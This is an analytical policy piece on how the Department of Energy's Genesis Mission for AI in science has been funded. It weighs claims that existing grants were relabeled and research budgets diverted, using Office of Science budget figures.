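The order provided no money, so the mission has relied on the 2025 law and existing DOE funds. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, attributes most of the funding to DOE's regular annual budget or to the laboratories' own research funds.

Part of the $320 million that DOE announced in December 2025 was existing funding under a new label. ModCon and the American Science Cloud received $70 million of it, and insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) lists 14 projects in robotics and automation. But Lockwood, who describes the money as "recolored," counts $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing program, and $16 million for the DIII-D fusion experiment. Zhang also found that DOE had first opened some of the competitions in 2024.

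The charge that DOE took money from other research is more serious than the charge that it relabeled grants, since relabeling doesn't harm the scientists who receive them. As Lockwood understands it, the $293 million came out of program offices' research budgets, and those offices' scientists then had to compete to win it back. Almeida (2026) writes in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* that nuclear physicists learned in March of cuts of roughly a third, although Congress had kept the Office of Science's total fairly steady. The one-third figure comes from a vendor's blog and remains unconfirmed.

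According to Zhang, in November 2026 Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

The suspicion is plausible because the Office of Science budget has barely grown. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities, companies and laboratories, asked for $10 billion for the office in 2028, which it said was $1.6 billion more than in 2026. That puts the 2026 budget at about $8.4 billion, only 2 percent above 2024. With so little growth, money for Genesis projects must be taken from something else, unless DOE would have funded much the same research anyway. It probably would have funded some of it. One of the October awards went to a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for calculations in particle physics, a field that DOE has supported for decades. Money could therefore stay within physics but move from scientists who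 do not use AI to those who do, in which case Gil and his critics would both be partly right.

The pressure on other fields may grow. The administration's 2027 request would cut DOE's computing research program by 1 percent and fusion by 6 percent, but would eliminate funding for atmospheric research. When DOE reorganized in November 2025, observers told the journalist Adrian Cho that the Office of Science could shrink until it held only the research the new priorities left out. The coalition, which has an obvious interest in larger budgets, included in its 2028 request both $400 million more for basic research and $600 million more for Genesis and other national missions. DOE could settle much of the argument by publishing what each program spent on research before and after Genesis launched, with relabeled projects counted separately.
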